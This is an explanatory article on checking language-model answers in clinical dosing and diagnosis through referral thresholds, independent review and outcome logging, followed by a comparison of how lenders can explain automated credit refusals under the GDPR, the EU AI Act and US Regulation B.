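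The cases are realistic but unusual, because journals publish unusual patients. The complete record may also include a biopsy result that almost establishes the diagnosis, which widens the gap. The same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, both played the patient and graded the diagnoses.

A hospital therefore can't set a referral threshold by measuring confidence on complete records and then apply it to a system that conducts its own interviews. It also can't use the length of an interview as a sign of thoroughness, because consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others, and for most models they were slightly longer. A clinicians' checklist, like the one for omissions in a trace, would be a better test, and the system could refer any case in which a question on the list remains unanswered.

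Models that can ask for more information or defer to a clinician do not always choose well. Yang and Wu created 200 situations by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the information about each of 50 synthetic patients. In each situation, the model could diagnose, ask for one more item or defer to a clinician, without knowing how much information remained hidden. The choices of Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differed in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where everything had already been revealed.

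Yang and Wu then compared the items Qwen asked for with items that a program picked at random. Qwen went on to diagnose in 67.6% of cases after an item it chose and in 57.1% after a random item. The diagnoses it made were about equally accurate, at 64.8% and 66.7% respectively. Choosing its own items may have made Qwen more likely to diagnose without making its diagnoses more accurate, although even the difference in how often it diagnosed was statistically uncertain.

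Qwen also did the task with only two options, to diagnose or abstain, and made 32 wrong diagnoses and 105 right ones. When it could also refer cases to a clinician, it referred 14 of the 32 misdiagnosed cases or diagnosed them correctly. But it made about as many new wrong diagnoses in other cases, and it no longer gave 43 of the 105 right ones. Nobody had labelled which cases needed a clinician, so the experiment can't show whether a given referral was justified.

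A model sometimes names the right next step in its reasoning and then gives a different final answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports this failure in 3% to 9% of items when nine models were tested on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. Having the model revise its answers might fix some of these errors, but it can also spoil right answers. It would be safer to have a separate program compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer and send any mismatch to an oncologist.

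Tests on real patients are rarer than benchmarks. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites a large study in which models with high examination scores gave recommendations of limited quality for real emergency-room visits. In 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on clinical reasoning tasks. According to Science Media Centre España's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the models' reasoning was still weakest at the initial diagnosis, when a system would first be used with a new patient, and the researchers concluded that a medical professional has to supervise the models.

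### How the system's answer affects the clinician

A referral helps only if the clinician can still recognise when the system's answer is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, makes that harder. Suppose the system is wrong in 30% of the cases it refers, and a clinician deciding alone would be wrong in 3% of them. A clinician who starts from the system's answer and misses 20% of its errors would leave 6% wrong, and would have to miss fewer than 10% to do better than the one deciding alone. Because the system's errors are concentrated in the cases it refers, an independent judgement is most useful there.

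Steyvers and Peters, drawing partly on a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, report that people rely heavily on verbal expressions of uncertainty when judging how far to trust an answer. Models seldom use such expressions, so people may trust an answer even more than the model's own overconfident score would justify. Steyvers and Peters add that people without expertise may be especially influenced by surface features, including the length of the answer. A junior doctor might therefore trust an answer of 2.25 ml more when it comes with three paragraphs of pharmacology than with one line, although the extra paragraphs do not correct the label.

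According to Liu and colleagues, studies have found that more faithful wording improves users' perception of how accurate a model is. A hospital can go further by having code, rather than the model, display a measured figure next to the answer, such as "86% of past answers with this score were right".

Explanations can also change how people judge themselves. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats. For each flat, the agents could predict the price themselves or delegate the task to an AI system without seeing its prediction first. A random half first saw charts of how the system generally weighed features such as floor area and year of construction.

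The agents' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 43.3 percentage points without the charts and by 29.3 points with them. About three quarters of the change came from lower confidence, which fell from 54.2% to 43.7%. The rest came from a rise in accuracy from 10.8% to 14.4%, which was not statistically significant. The agents who saw the charts also delegated more often and with better results. The improvement appeared only when the system's logic differed from the agent's own. A second experiment tested the same idea on loans with 200 finance and insurance professionals.

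The agents were right only about one time in eight, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have brought it closer to their accuracy. A specialist who is right 95% of the time could become less confident than she should be, a risk noted in an earlier summary of *Knowing (not) to know*. The experiments also can't show whether an explanation helps a doctor spot a wrong answer, because the participants didn't see the system's answer before they chose.

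Whether it does depends largely on what she can check. Compare two explanations of the same wrong dose:

- "The syrup contains 120 mg per ml, and 270 ÷ 120 = 2.25 ml."
- "I calculated the volume from the child's weight, following standard paediatric practice, and verified the result."

The first explanation states the false premise, so a pharmacist holding the bottle can catch it in seconds. The second gives her nothing to compare with the label. But even the first can make the error more convincing to someone who checks only the division and finds it correct. An explanation is most useful when it lists the facts the answer depends on, with the source of each, and when the reader has those sources and the time to check them.

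A hospital can test this on its own staff. It plants known errors in practice cases and randomly assigns clinicians to see the model's answer alone, the answer with an explanation, or no answer until they have recorded their own decision. It then counts the errors they miss, which gives the value of *s* for the referral rule. It also counts the correct answers they reject, to see whether a display that makes clinicians more suspicious also makes them discard good advice.

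### A defensible order of work

The costs and failures above suggest the following order. The last column gives the kind of evidence behind each step.

| Step | For the syrup | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent human judgement, where feasible | The pharmacist records her own volume before she sees the system's | The arithmetic of independent review |
| 2. Model answer | The system gives a volume and the figures it used | Benchmarks, mostly examination questions and simulated cases |
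| 3. Outside check | Code recalculates the volume from the label | Direct calculation |
| 4. Confidence | The system looks up how often similar answers with this score were right | Benchmarks, with large differences between tasks |
| 5. Referral | The system answers, asks or refers, according to the costs | Mixed results on synthetic patients; gains in other diagnostic AI |
| 6. Logged outcomes | The hospital records what happened and re-estimates the thresholds | Statistical method |

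None of this support comes from a randomised trial with patients. Von Zahn and colleagues randomly assigned people, but their result concerns what clinicians learn about the system before using it. For step 5, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite a 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues, in which deferring uncertain cases to clinicians improved accuracy and reduced clinicians' workload. That study concerned other kinds of diagnostic AI, so a hospital can't assume the same gains from a language model.

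If the pharmacist calculated the volume herself for every prescription, the system would save no labour. She can instead do this only for the referred cases, with the system's answer hidden until she has recorded her own. If the two volumes differ, she and the system have a specific discrepancy to resolve.

The outside check comes before the confidence score because a failed check should override the score. If the recalculated volume is 11.25 ml and the system's answer is 2.25 ml, the case goes to the pharmacist even if the system's confidence score is 99%.

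Setting the threshold requires two separate groups of past patients, one to choose it and one to test it. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) illustrates the method with compressed models that pass their least certain decisions to the uncompressed version. The researchers chose thresholds on 250 decisions and tested them on others, using only one per patient so that many similar decisions from the same patient could not exaggerate the strength of the evidence. They required an upper bound of 5% on the rate of disagreement with the uncompressed model. Across eleven models, disagreement averaged 2.9% on the decisions the compressed models kept and 45.3% on those they passed on. Agreement with a larger model doesn't prove that a decision is right, so a hospital would have to use confirmed outcomes instead.

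Once the system is running, clinicians see every case it refers to them but none that it answers alone, so errors in those answers may never be recorded. The hospital therefore also needs to send clinicians a random sample of the automatic answers, without marking them as automatic. If about 150 in a row contain no error, the error rate is probably below 2%. If one contains an error, the hospital needs to check more cases before it can conclude this. A new model version, a changed prompt or a newly stocked syrup can make the old figures invalid, and the count then has to start again.

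## Meeting legal duties to explain a decision

A lender whose system refuses loans automatically may owe each refused applicant an explanation. EU data protection law and US credit law define this duty differently, but both require the explanation to describe what the system actually did. A reason that the model writes afterwards may not meet that requirement, even if it is sensible and clear.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

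The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

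Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about her. If it does, she can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for her.

These rights can apply even when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it makes or ends a contract (described by the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). By similar reasoning, Article 22 probably still applies if a loan officer approves every refusal the model recommends, although SCHUFA did not concern that arrangement.

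In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, this information showed that CK had very good credit, the opposite of what the assessment had found.

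An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The CJEU did not adopt this list as a general minimum. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the actual result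 differed from the one the company had reported to her, the company had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the CJEU found such a rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

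A bank that rents a language model can disclose only the information it has, so its contract with the supplier should give it access to the prompt, settings, model version and logs. The model's billions of parameters would hardly help an applicant, even if the supplier released them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not the company that built the model.

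The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, except for the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. A dosing system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under Annex I, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

Article 86 applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if the process isn't fully automated. It could therefore help an applicant refused by a loan officer who had considered the model's recommendation. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published a commentary arguing that the article may have limited practical effect because of this restriction and because it covers only high-risk systems.

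It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The European Parliament and Council then adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the postponement doesn't mention it. A law firm's alert, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that provisions not yet in force apply from 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus postponed them. On that reading, Article 86 already applies.

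Two other provisions complicate this reading. The Omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its system is not yet high-risk. Also, if a high-risk system is in service before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operators under the amended Article 111(2) only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Taken literally, this would prevent an applicant from using Article 86 against a private bank that keeps its current system unchanged, even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

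However, the European Parliament and Council explain this exemption mainly as relief for providers, who would otherwise have to change existing products to meet new requirements. A court could therefore decide that it doesn't remove an applicant's right to an explanation. Until this question is settled, a bank would be unwise to cite the delay as a reason for refusing an explanation. In the meantime, applicants refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR.

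### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

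In *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, such as the age of their car.

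The notice can be short. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining that the period was too short, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An American notice can therefore satisfy the law with much less detail about the procedure than the GDPR requires.

When a lender combines a scoring system with personal judgement, its reasons for refusing a loan must come from the part that the applicant failed. If the applicant's score is borderline and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both. By analogy, a lender that uses a language model to decide borderline cases would have to identify the factors the model used as well as those in the score.

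In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with 66 other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed it as withdrawn in June 2026. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

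The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in place. Lenders must still give accurate, specific reasons, and the commentary on those reasons has no exemption for complex systems. But lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit statement of how the duty applies to algorithms, which leaves more room for dispute about borderline practices.

### Four explanations of one refusal

None of these legal texts mentions reasoning traces or self-explanations, so the following comparison is an inference from their wording. A court or regulator might reach a different conclusion.

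Suppose a bank in the EU refuses an applicant who earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and started her job four months ago. In the first three rows of the table, a language model made the decision. In the last row, the model only extracted facts from her documents, and ordinary code applied a scorecard to them.

| Explanation | What it shows about the procedure | Records she needs to contest the refusal |
|---|---|---|
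| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote before deciding, which may omit factors that affected the decision | Her application, the full prompt and trace, the settings and the model version |
| Self-explanation: "Your job is too recent" | Nothing reliable until tests confirm the reason | The request for an explanation, the reply and the results of tests on each stated reason |
| Tested counterfactual: "With an income of €36,000, we would have granted the loan" | One change that reverses the decision | Every altered application, the decision in each run and a list of the facts the bank varied |
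| Scorecard | The rule that produced the refusal | Her documents, the extracted values, the points and the pass mark used that day |

The full trace is a poor explanation under the GDPR because it recounts every step, and the explanation must be concise. A shorter version could still omit an influence such as her postcode, as the tests with planted hints showed. In the United States, that omission would make the notice inaccurate if the postcode was a principal reason for the decision. The trace may still be useful evidence. If the bank stores it with her application, it is probably personal data about her, and she may be able to get a copy under the GDPR's general right of access, subject to the rights of others.

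An untested self-explanation has the same weakness as the statement Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK. The phrase "equal weighting" did not explain the assessment that led to her refusal, although it sounded like a description of the procedure. Before the bank writes that the applicant's job is too recent, it needs test results showing that this was the reason for the decision.

The counterfactual has the strongest support in the case law, because the CJEU said this kind of information could be enough. But it covers only one factor, and others, such as her postcode, may also have affected the decision. The bank should also list the data it used, because the CJEU requires that she understand which data those were.

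A counterfactual also gives different information from an American notice of reasons. The scorecard below has a pass mark of 47, and its last column shows the average points of applicants who scored at or just above that mark.

| Factor | Points rule | Applicant | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, €30,000 | 1 per €1,000 | 30 | 29 |
| Debt, €8,000 | 30, minus 3 per €1,000 | 6 | 9 |
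| Time in job, four months | 5 in the first year, 15 after that | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | 41 | 48 |

An income of €36,000 would have brought her to 47 points, so the counterfactual is correct. However, the CFPB accepts a method that selects the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average of those who narrowly passed. By that method, the main reasons are her time in the job, which scored 5 points below the average, and her debt, which scored 3 below. Her income scored above the average, so it isn't a reason. The CFPB also accepts a comparison with all applicants, which could give a different result. A lender that operates in both the EU and the United States should therefore calculate the reasons separately from the counterfactual.

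The scorecard is the easiest of the four to defend under both laws because the bank can show the rule it applied. The bank should still explain the result in plain language, since the CJEU does not accept a complex formula as an explanation. A short letter could state the three factors, the points she received for each and the changes that would have been enough to change the decision.

This advantage disappears if the model does more than extract facts. Suppose the bank has it rate the "stability" of each applicant's employment from 1 to 10 and adds that rating to the score. The bank can show the arithmetic, but it also has to explain how the model arrived at the rating, which raises the same problems as in the first three rows. The bank can avoid this by restricting the model to values that an employee can check against a document.

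The records make such an error easy to correct. Suppose the applicant has worked for the same employer for three years, but the model mistook the date of her latest contract for the start of her job. She sees "four months" in the explanation and sends the bank her first contract. An employee corrects the date, which raises her total from 41 to 51, and the bank can grant the loan.
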